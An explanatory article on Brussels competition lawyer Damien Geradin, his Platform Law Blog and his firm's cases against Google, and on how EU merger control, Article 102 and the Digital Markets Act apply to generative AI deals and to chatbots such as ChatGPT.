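# Damien Geradin on generative AI, competition law and the EU Digital Markets Act

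## Damien Geradin, his blog and the EU rules he writes about

Damien Geradin is a competition lawyer in Brussels and a professor of competition law and economics at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Competition law prohibits cartels, abuses of market power and mergers that would leave customers with too little choice. Geradin writes about how these rules apply to large technology companies and represents businesses that sue such companies, especially Google. His law firm publishes The Platform Law Blog, which has followed EU policy on digital platforms since 2020. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, now raises many of the same legal questions, partly because Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon build it or finance the companies that do.

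### Career

Geradin earned a master's degree in law at King's College London in 1990 and a doctorate at Cambridge in 1995, according to Chambers' *Damien Geradin*, a profile in a directory that ranks lawyers, whose biographical section his own firm supplied. He became a partner in the Brussels office of Covington & Burling, a large American firm. Informa Connect's *Damien Geradin*, a conference biography, adds that he co-headed the firm's European litigation practice. In 2015 he left for Euclid Law, a small specialist firm.

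Geradin Partners opened on 13 January 2020. It was in effect Euclid's Brussels office under a new name, with two partners, one counsel and seven associates, as PYMNTS's *EU* (2020) reported. The firm has since added a London office, and much of its litigation against Google is now in the British courts.

Alongside his practice, Geradin holds a tenured chair at Tilburg and a visiting post at University College London. He founded the *Journal of Competition Law & Economics* and still helps edit it. Chambers credits him with more than 20 books and 140 articles and chapters. Besides Big Tech, he has long worked on telecoms regulation and on standard-essential patents, which are patents that a manufacturer must use to make a product that follows a technical standard such as 4G.

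UK Parliament's *Professor Damien Geradin* lists four transcripts of his oral evidence, dated 13 July 2020, 9 March 2021, 8 February 2022 and 30 June 2023. The first entry gives only his Tilburg chair, although his firm was by then six months old, so readers would not learn from it that he also had clients. The three later entries give both the chair and the firm. A committee clerk may have chosen how to describe him in 2020, so the omission may not have been his decision.

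### The Platform Law Blog

Geradin announced the blog on 29 April 2020. In his launch post (The Platform Law Blog, 2020), he said it would cover digital platforms and the issues they raise for competition policy and privacy. Two weeks later the firm set up a "Platform Law Practice" on the same subjects, advertising it as the first of its kind. The blog is therefore both commentary and, like most law-firm blogs, a way of finding clients.

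One of the earliest posts dealt with Google's plan to stop supporting third-party cookies, the small files advertisers use to follow people from site to site, in its Chrome browser. The plan mattered a great deal to publishers that depend on advertising. By 2021 the blog's main subject was app stores. Geradin's own posts from that year and early 2022 cover the Dutch competition authority's decision against Apple over payments in dating apps, the American judgment in *Epic Games v Apple*, and a British study of mobile ecosystems that he called "a great piece of work" in his headline. The headline of another post was a question about whether Apple was a threat to the rule of law. He also wrote about the design of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's regulation for the largest platforms, while legislators were still negotiating it.

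Geradin takes clear sides in these posts, but he does not oppose every large company or support every regulatory text. He contrasted Microsoft's willingness to accept regulation with Apple's and Google's resistance, and warned that the DMA could fail if its drafters strayed from its principles.

The blog has since come to cover more subjects and is less his own work. The 2025 posts listed on LexBlog, a network that carries law blogs, dealt with the enforcement of the DMA, an American ruling that Google had monopolised two advertising technology markets, and above all the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on illegal content and transparency online. In 2026 the firm's lawyers also wrote about price-parity clauses, and LexBlog carried a post on the tax treatment of virtual gold in the game *RuneScape*. Geradin's colleague Konstantina Bania writes regularly for the blog. Others also contribute,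 and LexBlog's listings often name no author, so a post does not necessarily reflect Geradin's opinion, even though the firm bears his name.

### Clients

When Geradin Partners launched, PYMNTS reported that it worked for none of the "GAFA" companies (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon) and advised companies that had issues with them, including news publishers. In its May 2020 announcement, as published by Competition Policy International under the title *Geradin Partners sets up digital platform law practice*, the firm cited experience of advising both platforms and the businesses that rely on them. In the large lawsuits on public record, however, the firm has acted against Google.

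Two of the cases concern advertising technology, or ad tech, the chain of software through which websites sell advertising space. On 28 February 2024, a group of European media companies sued Google in the District Court of Amsterdam for about €2.1 billion (*European news media file €2.1 billion ad tech claim against Google*, 2024). The Dutch firm Stek, which published that announcement, brought the case with Geradin Partners. The claimants included Axel Springer and Schibsted; Claims Journal (2024) counted 32, while Geradin spoke of 34. He said in Stek's announcement that Google's wrongdoing was "now plain for all to see". British publishers have a parallel claim for £13.6 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Publishers' case against Google to go to trial*. Hausfeld's *Multi-billion Google Ad Tech claim certified by UK Competition Appeal Tribunal* lists Geradin among the lawyers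 leading it. The litigation funder Harbour agreed to finance both actions, according to the firm's own announcement, reported in Adgully's *Google faces €25bn suits in Europe over ad-tech practices*.

The third case is about Google's Play Store. Barry Rodger, a law professor, is suing for £1.04 billion on behalf of UK app developers, and XXIV Old Buildings' *The Competition Appeal Tribunal rejects Google's application* lists Geradin first among the instructing solicitors. The claim is "opt-out", so every eligible developer is included unless they withdraw. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment (CPO Variation Application)* (2026) rejected Google's request to make a group of larger developers opt in instead. Scottish Legal News' *Google to face september trial* reported that the trial would last eleven weeks from 28 September 2026. When the case began, Geradin said in App Developer Magazine's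 *UK android app developers file class action suit against Google* that Google "continues to use its monopoly position to force out competition".

Search advertisers are the newest group. Geradin Partners and KP Law instructed the claimant's barristers in *Or Brook Class Representative Limited v Google Inc & Others*, in which the Competition Appeal Tribunal gave a judgment on 5 August 2026. The claimant alleges abuse in mobile operating systems, app distribution, general search and search advertising. The estimated damages are around £5 billion, according to the Tribunal's summary. The three British claims total nearly £20 billion.

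Geradin has also worked on the public side of the ad tech dispute. *Europe's Stalled Breakup* (2025), The Capitol Forum's notice for an interview with him, calls him one of the lead lawyers behind the European Commission's case against Google. That wording is loose, because the Commission (the EU's executive and competition authority) runs its own cases, and outside lawyers act for complainants or other interested parties. Public cases matter to private claimants because many private claims are "follow-on" actions, in which the claimant can rely on an authority's finding of an infringement and mainly has to prove the loss. *Compensation for the Damages Caused by Google* (Wick, 2025), a set of slides by a lawyer at Geradin Partners, reports that companies brought damages claims in nearly every major European jurisdiction after the Commission's 2017 decision on Google's shopping search service.

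A Commission decision against Google, or a broad reading of what counts as abuse, can therefore be worth a lot of money to the firm's clients. Geradin's press statements in these cases are advocacy and carry no independent weight on whether Google broke the law. His signed posts and academic articles deserve more weight, since readers can check their legal reasoning against the statutes and judgments they cite. They may also benefit from the litigation, which gives him a close view of how platforms respond to orders. His policy preferences (more enforcement, sooner, with stronger remedies) are the part of his writing that matches his clients' interests most closely, and they warrant the same discount as those of a lawyer who acts for the platforms. Geradin does not appear to have publicly answered a charge of partiality.

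A law firm other than Geradin's brought the June 2025 publisher complaints against Google about AI Overviews, the generated answers in Google Search, and described them in The Sling.

### Three legal instruments

EU law offers three main ways to deal with a technology company's power over AI: merger control, the ban on abuse of dominance, and the DMA. All three often concern foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that can support many different applications. *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023), an academic paper on extending the DMA to such models, uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example.

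Under the EU Merger Regulation, companies must notify the Commission of a lasting change of control if their turnover is above set thresholds, and they may not complete the deal until it has approved. The main threshold is €5 billion of combined worldwide turnover, with at least two of the companies each making more than €250 million in the EU. "Control" means the possibility of exercising decisive influence over another company, so a minority stake can be enough, while even a huge investment may not be. The Commission closed its merger review of Microsoft and OpenAI because it found no "control on a lasting basis", according to Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, quoted in The Decoder's *EU regulators eye potential anti-competitive effects of Microsoft's OpenAI partnership*. To block a merger, the Commission must show that it would significantly impede effective competition,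 and since a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice it must show this to be more likely than not. It has strict deadlines of 25 working days for an initial review and normally 90 more for an in-depth investigation, with some extensions. Most deals are approved, though Fortune (2024) noted that officials are willing to veto them. Mondaq's *Competition law in the digital age* explains that the Court's *Towercast* judgment also allows authorities to examine a deal below the thresholds afterwards as a possible abuse of dominance.

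That second instrument is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. It prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position, but does not prohibit dominance itself. The authority must therefore define a market and prove that the company dominates it and that the conduct can harm competition. The company may then try to show an objective justification. A private claimant who cannot rely on an earlier decision must prove the same things as the authority. Cases begin only after the conduct has started, and they have no deadline. The Commission opened its Google Shopping investigation in 2010 and issued its decision in 2017, which the Court of Justice upheld in 2024.

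In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, which stop the conduct while the investigation continues. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* traces this power to Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the EU's procedural law for antitrust. The Commission must find an infringement "at first sight" and a risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It used the power against Meta in a dispute over rival AI assistants on WhatsApp. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), it opened the investigation in December 2025 and issued the order on 9 June 2026, before reaching a final decision on abuse.

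The DMA, adopted in 2022, turns the order round. The Commission first designates a company as a gatekeeper, and a fixed list of duties then applies to it in advance, with no need to define a market or prove an abuse. A gatekeeper is a company whose service is an important gateway between businesses and their users, and eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* gives the reason for singling it out: such a company can act as a bottleneck. Only a core platform service can lead to designation. Article 2(2) lists ten kinds:

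- online intermediation services, such as marketplaces and app stores
- search engines
- social networks
- video-sharing platforms
- messaging services
- operating systems
- web browsers
- virtual assistants
- cloud computing
- online advertising services

Generative AI is not on the list. Timing had something to do with it, since the law entered into force in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, November 2022, as Hausfeld's *Regulating artificial intelligence* points out. (Hausfeld is also Geradin Partners' co-counsel in the British ad tech claim.)

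Designation depends mostly on size. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has €7.5 billion of annual EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, provides the same core platform service in at least three member states, and reaches 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU through that service. The turnover and user figures must generally hold for three years. To avoid designation, the company must then show that its service is not an important gateway. By February 2025 there were seven gatekeepers with 24 core platform services, according to LexBlog's *When the Rubber Hits the Digital Road* (2025), but the Commission had accepted the arguments for leaving out Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, among others.

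After designation, a gatekeeper has six months to comply. If the Commission suspects a breach, it aims to decide within a year. Its first two decisions, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, took about thirteen months. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and gatekeepers must also tell the Commission about planned acquisitions, as WilmerHale's *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2025) notes. This reporting duty gives the Commission no new power to block a deal. The DMA does not replace Article 102. A joint paper on the European Commission's website treats them as overlapping regimes, so a gatekeeper that is also dominant can face both.

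### Statements on generative AI

There is no dated list of Geradin's own statements on generative AI to give, because no post, paper or interview by him on the subject has come to light. His posts of 2021 and early 2022 predate ChatGPT, and the published topics of his Capitol Forum interview of 7 August 2025 are ad tech and the DMA. The blog's writing on AI carries other names, or none:

- July 2023: Bania (2023), in *Generative AI And The Media Sector*, on a legal and policy agenda for the media.
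- 2024: Barennes and Belle, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Competition*, on the French competition authority's opinion of 28 June 2024.
- 2026: a post on warnings about the dangers of AI, which LexBlog lists without an author.

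## Market concentration, AI partnerships and the limits of merger control

With nothing by Geradin on generative AI itself to draw on, his closest published views on market concentration and deals with AI developers are older and more general. In *What Should EU Competition Policy do to Address the Concerns*, a short paper submitted to the Commission ahead of a January 2019 conference, he argued that under-enforcement can do particular damage in digital markets because a platform controls access to other companies' products as well as its own. He also asked authorities to look for conduct by dominant platforms that makes it harder for others to innovate. Someone with those views might well favour close scrutiny of AI partnerships, but that is a guess, since the paper predates ChatGPT by about four years.

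### Concentration in the AI supply chain

A company that wants to train a foundation model needs specialised chips, data centres, a great deal of data and engineers with rare skills, and then a way to reach users. Competition authorities worry that companies with a strong position at one of these layers will use it to gain an advantage at the next. In its June 2024 opinion, which Barennes and Belle covered on the Geradin Partners blog, the French competition authority said that Alphabet and Microsoft operate at every layer, while Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia operate only at some (Autorité de la concurrence, 2025, English version).

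At the bottom of the chain, Nvidia supplies most of the chips used for training. Developers usually program them through CUDA, Nvidia's software, so changing supplier means reworking code as well as buying new hardware. Google and Amazon also design chips, which reduces dependence on Nvidia but strengthens two companies that already have large cloud businesses.

Most generative AI developers rent their computing power from cloud companies. *The Generative AI Challenges for Competition Authorities*, a 2024 article, describes a trend towards concentration of the cloud market around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which are also the developers' main partners. Customers switching cloud providers may face data transfer fees, restrictive software licences and incompatible systems. A cloud company that invests in a developer is both its supplier and its part-owner, and often its competitor.

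Data is a less clear-cut case. The owner of a search engine or a video platform has material that a start-up cannot easily get, and licences from publishers cost money. But *Competition in Generative AI*, an assessment by the German think tank cep, identifies collective licensing and synthetic data, which models generate, as counterweights. cep is more concerned about distribution. Large technology companies can build generative AI into products that people already use, while a developer without such products must attract users from scratch. In June 2024 the Commission decided to question market participants about a distribution arrangement under which Samsung pre-installed Google's small model Gemini Nano on some of its devices.

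*Decoding competition concerns in generative AI* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025) lists talent as a key input alongside computing power and data. This is why authorities have begun to consider whether recruitment can amount to a merger.

Bologa (2026) wrote in *AI Antitrust* on 1 December that regulators in Europe and the United States were investigating the risk that key parts of the AI supply chain would become monopolies. That same week, France hosted a G7 competition summit on AI's key inputs, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

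### The case for the partnerships

Barnett (2026) argues that partnerships between large platforms and AI developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, since the platforms have money and data centres and the developers know how to build models. Developers also typically work with several platforms, so no single platform can easily exclude the others.

Deals from 2025 and 2026 support his view on exclusivity. Amazon and Google were already Anthropic's largest backers when, in November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in the company and Nvidia up to $10 billion. That month, OpenAI signed a $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services, and in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. But the same few companies are the investors or suppliers in all of these deals. A developer with three cloud partners can make them compete for its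 business, but this doesn't help a new developer without a cloud partner.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew without such backing, is better evidence of open entry. In January 2025 it released a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model on several tests, and let anyone download it. The French developer Mistral is a mixed case. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the chip equipment maker ASML, but Nvidia joined that round and Microsoft had invested a small sum in 2024.

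RBB Economics, which advises companies in competition cases, goes further in *Why current GenAI market dynamics suggest competition is working*. It sees "vibrant competition" and adds that no partnership has so far turned out to raise competition concerns. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because in the best-known cases the authorities concluded that they had no power to review the partnership and so never decided whether it harmed competition.

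In a speech reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), a Commission representative called AI partnerships pro-competitive in principle because they give developers access to what they need, but warned that exclusive rights could entrench a strong company's position. Barnett and the Commission thus disagree more about how closely to watch the terms of partnerships than about whether partnerships are useful.

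### The control test: Microsoft and OpenAI

A merger review in the EU follows a fixed order:

1. The Commission asks whether the deal brings a lasting change of control. If it does not, the review ends there.
2. If control does change, the companies compare their turnover with the EU thresholds, and must notify the deal if they meet them.
3. If they fall short, national authorities can review the deal under their own laws. They can also ask the Commission to take it over, under Article 22 of the Regulation.

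Only then does anyone examine whether the deal would harm competition. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI never got past the first step.

Control usually comes from a majority of the votes, or from a veto over strategic matters such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Under the Commission's guidance, in rarer cases, long-term supply contracts or loans, combined with a link such as a shareholding, can also make one company so dependent on another that the second in effect controls it. This was the more plausible theory for OpenAI, which relied on Microsoft for both money and computing power.

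Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. By June 2024 the total had reached $13 billion, according to Vestager in AP's *Euro monopoly watchdogs bare their teeth anew at Microsoft-OpenAI deal*. OpenAI agreed to run its models only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In return for its money, Microsoft received a licence to OpenAI's technology and a claim on part of the profits, but it had no seat on the board of the non-profit that governed OpenAI.

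On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with almost no warning to Microsoft. Microsoft offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman returned as chief executive under a largely new board. Microsoft then obtained a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

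These events drew the attention of the Commission, which said in January 2024 that it was considering whether the investment fell under merger law. Vestager wanted to know what the "real relationship" between the companies was, as The Star's *Microsoft's 'real relationship' with OpenAI is key EU focus* (2024) reported. The affair offers evidence both for and against the view that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Microsoft's offer helped to reverse the board's decision, which suggests a great deal of influence. But a company with control could have prevented the dismissal, whereas Microsoft could only react to it, with an offer that any employer with enough money could have made.

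The Commission concluded that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. Fortune reported this in April 2024, citing people familiar with the matter, and Vestager confirmed it on 28 June. Nobody had formally notified the deal, so there is no published decision explaining the reasoning. Vestager still warned that partnerships must not become "a disguise for one partner getting a controlling influence over the other", and announced that officials would ask Microsoft's rivals about the exclusivity clauses (Fortune, *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment*, 2024). Those questions fall under antitrust law, where the Commission does not need to prove control, although under Article 102 it must prove that Microsoft dominates a market.

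The British test is easier to meet, but Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI still did not qualify for review. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can examine a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's commercial policy, which is less than control. UK law treats a later move from material influence to control as a new merger. The CMA's decision of March 2025 therefore depended largely on timing, as WilmerHale's *AI and EU Merger Control* (2025) explains. When Microsoft first gained its influence, in 2019, OpenAI sold no products in the UK. The changes in OpenAI's governance in 2023 did not increase Microsoft's level of control, so they were not a new merger. This leaves a gap in merger control, because an investor can acquire influence over a start-up before it has any products and keep that influence without review as the start-up grows.

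Microsoft and OpenAI have since loosened their ties. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity over new computing capacity for a right of first refusal. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the new for-profit company and gave up that right, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through other clouds. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board, so a 27% stake does not by itself give Microsoft control. The case for an Article 102 investigation of the exclusivity clauses is also weaker than it was in 2024, although the purchase commitment still gives Microsoft a large share of OpenAI's spending.

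### Turnover and referrals: Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection AI, a much smaller company founded in 2022, had built a foundation model and a chatbot named Pi. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired two of Inflection's three co-founders and several of their colleagues. Nearly all the staff eventually moved to Microsoft, which also obtained rights to use Inflection's technology. Press reports put the price at about $650 million. Lawyers call this an acqui-hire, in which the buyer hires most of a company's key staff, often with a licence to its technology, without buying the company itself. Haekens (2026) notes in *Reverse Acquihires in AI* that Inflection still exists and mainly licenses its technology to other companies.

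Ordinary recruitment is not a merger, because the former employer stays in business and can hire replacements. But the Merger Regulation covers purchases of assets as well as shares, provided the assets make up a business with a market position. Inflection's team and technology made up such a business. The Commission concluded, as The Logic reported, that the agreements transferred Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots to Microsoft and therefore amounted to a merger, but Microsoft disagreed.

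The deal passed the first step but failed the second. Even the lower of the EU's two sets of thresholds requires at least two of the companies to have more than €100 million of turnover each in the EU. Inflection, a two-year-old company with a free chatbot, was unlikely to reach that, and WilmerHale reports that it did not meet national turnover thresholds either.

This is common when large platforms buy young companies. The platforms now subject to the DMA have bought nearly 700 companies since 2000, but only 19 of their attempted acquisitions were notified to the Commission as mergers, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Reinforcing EU merger control against the risks of acquisitions by big tech*. A start-up's turnover reflects only its sales so far, so it is a poor guide to how strong a competitor the company might become, especially in AI, where companies spend heavily for years before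 they earn much.

For a few years the Commission could get around this problem by using Article 22, which lets member states refer mergers that fall below the EU thresholds. Until 2021, requests had come only from authorities that could review the deal themselves or had no merger law at all. The Commission then began to encourage requests from authorities whose own laws did not cover the deal. Under this policy it reviewed, and in 2022 prohibited, the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, an American developer of cancer blood tests with no turnover in the EU. Seven member states asked it to examine Microsoft and Inflection on the same basis.

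On 3 September 2024, before the Commission had decided on those requests, the Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina/Grail* that the policy was unlawful. The Commission may not accept a referral from an authority that has a merger law but no jurisdiction over the deal under that law (Geisel and Bourgeois, *How Illumina/Grail Is Affecting EU Merger Control 1 Year On*, 2025). The Court found that legislators had meant Article 22 to help countries without merger control, and later to spare companies several parallel national reviews. They had not meant it as a "corrective mechanism" for deals that the thresholds leave out, according to Willkie's *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition* (2024). The seven member states withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the file.

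Germany came closer to having jurisdiction. German law has a second threshold, based on the price of a deal, for companies with little turnover. According to Clifford Chance's *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control* (2024), the Federal Cartel Office announced on 29 November 2024 that hiring a team can be a merger under German law, and that the hiring of Inflection's team was one. But the price threshold applies only if the target has substantial operations in Germany, and LexBlog notes that Inflection had no such operations.

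The Commission's inability to act perhaps mattered little in this case. The CMA, which did have jurisdiction, examined the deal's effects and cleared it after an initial review, as Steptoe's *Forecasting merger control at the frontier* recounts. Vestager told The Logic that it was "not a given" that the Commission would have objected to an ordinary purchase of such a small company. One objection to the CMA's approach, made in Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*, is that authorities should look beyond the companies' current products when the buyer is mainly acquiring people. The objection has some force, because Inflection's team was worth far more to Microsoft than Pi's share of the chatbot market. But following it would require authorities to predict what a group of engineers might otherwise have built, and they would often be wrong.

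### Other ways to reach small deals

Several member states can "call in" a merger below their normal thresholds if they think it might harm competition. Wilson Sonsini lists Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. An authority that uses this power has its own jurisdiction over the merger, so it can validly refer it to the Commission under Article 22. Italy called in Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software allocates work among AI chips, and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions in December 2024. Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail* cites the case as proof that referrals are still possible after the judgment.

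The legal basis is less secure than that suggests, because the Court had stressed that companies must be able to foresee which authority will review their deal, and a discretionary call-in power makes this difficult. Nvidia challenged the referral in the EU's General Court. Wilson Sonsini's *Summary of Key Developments* (2025) reports that, in a separate case on 2 July 2025, the same court upheld a referral of a Luxembourg drinks merger. Luxembourg had no merger law at the time, so the ruling confirms the original use of Article 22 but does not settle how far call-in powers can extend its use.

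France's competition authority has relied on the 2023 *Towercast* judgment to treat a completed acquisition as an abuse of dominance. In November 2025 it fined the medical booking service Doctolib about €4.7 million for several abuses, including its 2018 purchase of its main rival. Only €50,000 of the fine was for the purchase, because the law had been unclear at the time.

The *Towercast* route has serious limits for AI deals. Crowell & Moring's *The EU Court of Justice's Judgment in Illumina/Grail* describes it as very slow. It is also of little use to the Commission, because the regulation that gives the Commission its antitrust powers does not apply to mergers. The buyer must also already be dominant. To challenge Microsoft's deal with Inflection this way, an authority would have had to show that Microsoft dominated a market and that the deal seriously weakened competition in it. In March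 2024, Microsoft was a challenger in both chatbots and foundation models.

Geradin takes no position in his known writing on call-in powers, *Towercast* or the duty to report acquisitions. In *Strengthening effective antitrust enforcement in digital platform markets*, Geradin and Katsifis (2022) proposed that authorities presume harm in limited circumstances and make more use of remedies that restore lost competition. Both proposals would help an authority with a *Towercast* case, but they concern the conduct of dominant companies in general.

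Article 14 of the DMA requires gatekeepers to report digital mergers to the Commission, even those below the merger control thresholds, and the Commission passes the information to the member states. Microsoft reported the Inflection deal under this article while denying that it was a merger, according to Bird & Bird's *When does the hiring of another company's staff require merger control approval?* The duty helps authorities learn of a deal in time, but it covers only mergers, so it does not apply to a partnership without a change of control, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI.

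The merger reform under way in 2026 does not close these gaps. The Commission published draft merger guidelines in the spring, and in September its competition chief still expected to complete the reform by the end of the year, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. The draft gives more weight to efficiencies, meaning benefits such as lower costs or faster innovation that can offset harm to competition, according to lawyers at Slaughter and May in Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*. That would help companies that defend AI deals on Barnett's grounds. But the guidelines explain how the Commission assesses mergers it can already review. They cannot change the control test or the turnover thresholds, which are in the Merger Regulation. The same limit applies to cep's proposal for fast-track merger reviews of major AI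 partnerships when a partnership brings no control. The member states would have to amend the Regulation by unanimous vote.

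## Whether the Digital Markets Act can reach generative AI

The DMA can apply without a change of control, so it avoids the obstacle that ended the Commission's review of Microsoft and OpenAI. However, it covers only a closed list of core platform services, which does not include generative AI. An AI product can still fall under the DMA if it is part of a listed service or qualifies as one. Whether the DMA applies therefore differs between an assistant built into a phone, a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and a model that other companies use to build their own products.

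### Geradin's posts on gatekeepers

Geradin's known posts on the DMA date from the negotiations over its text, so they are only indirect evidence of what he would think about generative AI. In *The DMA should stay true to its principles, or it could fail* (The Platform Law Blog, 8 November 2021), he treated the gateway between businesses and users as the law's core idea, and thought the proposal was right to impose duties on the platforms that operate one. In another post, he called the law's declared aims, fairness and contestability (markets that newcomers can enter), "more desirable than ever". In the headline of a post from early 2022, he called the designation of gatekeepers "one needed area of improvement".

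If designation depends on being a gateway, a chatbot through which businesses find their customers looks like a good candidate, but power alone does not seem to qualify a model. This is an inference from posts written before ChatGPT existed, and Geradin might reject it. Someone who wants the DMA to stay true to its principles could also object to stretching its categories to fit a new technology.

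### The designation test

A company that offers a service listed in the Digital Markets Act first checks whether it meets the thresholds for company size, end users and business users. If it does, it must notify the Commission within two months (HSF Kramer, *Digital Markets Act overview*, 2024). The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. A dominant company is not necessarily a gatekeeper, because none of the thresholds measures market power.

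According to Linklaters' *Are you a CPS provider?*, the Commission may reject the company's arguments against designation if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If they do, it has five months to investigate. Companies have a real chance of avoiding designation this way. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), the Commission accepted seven of 15 such requests outright, rejected three and investigated five. Google and Microsoft, for example, kept Gmail and Outlook.com out of the law because email runs on open standards and the two services were not important gateways for businesses.

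ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was less successful when it argued that TikTok was a challenger to Meta's older networks. In July 2024 the EU's General Court found that TikTok had quickly consolidated its position. ByteDance's appeal was still pending when the Commission published the staff document in April 2026.

The Commission can also designate a service below the thresholds after a market investigation. It must show that the company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, that its service is an important gateway, and that its position is entrenched and durable or foreseeably will be. The Commission designated Apple's iPadOS this way in April 2024. If a company's position is not yet entrenched, the Commission may impose only a limited set of duties, but it had never used this option by the time of the staff document.

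### AI built into a designated service

A gatekeeper's duties already cover AI features that are an integral part of a designated service, according to the European Commission's *DMA Review*, a set of questions and answers. Some duties also apply to AI products that a gatekeeper offers separately.

One of these, Article 5(2), requires a gatekeeper to get a user's consent before it combines personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or uses the data there. For instance, Google would need consent to use someone's search history in a separate Gemini app. According to the staff document, more than 45% of users withhold consent at some gatekeepers, and the share reaches 90% in some situations. Refusals on that scale reduce a data advantage that a new AI developer could not easily match.

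Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper that makes an operating system to give other companies the same access to hardware and software features as its own services have, free of charge. The maker of the operating system decides which AI assistants can respond to a spoken command, read what is on the screen and act inside other apps, and these abilities make an assistant much more useful. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened a proceeding to specify what Google must do on Android.

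Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, expects effective access to raise the return on founding an AI company in Europe. She sees the remaining gap at Apple, whose compliance will determine whether its Gemini partnership with Google needs investigating. Năsulea and Năsulea (2026), in *The DMA Compliance Trap*, object that the Commission is making AI less secure. The concern is reasonable, since an assistant that can read a screen can read private messages. But Article 6(7) lets the gatekeeper take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system, so the dispute is over which restrictions meet that standard.

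A second proceeding, opened on the same day, concerns Article 6(11), which requires Google to offer other search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Chatbots that provide search may qualify as recipients. Click data would help them judge which web pages people find useful, which Google has learned from its own users over many years.

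The Commission has also obtained results without a formal proceeding. Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to make default settings easy to change, and Microsoft now lets users assign the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to another AI service.

Bundling is harder to reach. Article 5(8) prevents a gatekeeper from making people sign up for one service in order to use another, but only if both are core platform services. Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act* cites the legal scholar Ayşe Gizem Yaşar and her coauthors for the point that the rule may not stop Google from using its other products to promote Gemini until generative AI is on the list of core platform services. The ban on self-preferencing in Article 6(5) may fill part of this gap, most obviously in Google Search.

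### Standalone chatbots: the example of ChatGPT

OpenAI publishes EU user figures for ChatGPT's search function because the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires search engines to report them at least every six months. The function had an average of 41.3 million monthly users in the six months to March 2025. *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* (Jahangir, 2025) reported the next figure, 120.4 million. In September 2026, Tech Policy Press' *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* put it at 159.1 million.

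On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. OpenAI has four months to comply with additional duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the decision covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information from the web but excludes the conversation itself.

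A contributor to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for this classification in February, reasoning that a service's function matters even if it writes an answer instead of listing links. The argument also applies to the DMA, whose definition of a search engine is almost the same. Both laws cover services that search, in principle, all websites and return results in any format. The Commission would find it awkward to call ChatGPT's search function a search engine under one law but not the other.

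That still doesn't make OpenAI a gatekeeper. Under the DSA, 45 million monthly users are enough for designation, while the DMA has further requirements. In a September 2022 blog post, which PYMNTS excerpted, Geradin's colleague Bania warned against confusing the two because the criteria, the process and the method of counting users all differ.

OpenAI easily exceeds the DMA's company-value threshold of €75 billion. Microsoft's stake of about 27% was worth roughly $135 billion in October 2025, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Most search engines also easily meet the threshold of 10,000 business users, because the DMA counts the businesses whose websites are in the index. OpenAI might reply that ChatGPT relies partly on other companies' indexes.

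Time is the larger obstacle, because a service must meet the user thresholds for three financial years. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search function at the end of October 2024. If OpenAI's financial year is the calendar year, 2025 is the first year that can count, so the presumption could not apply before early 2028.

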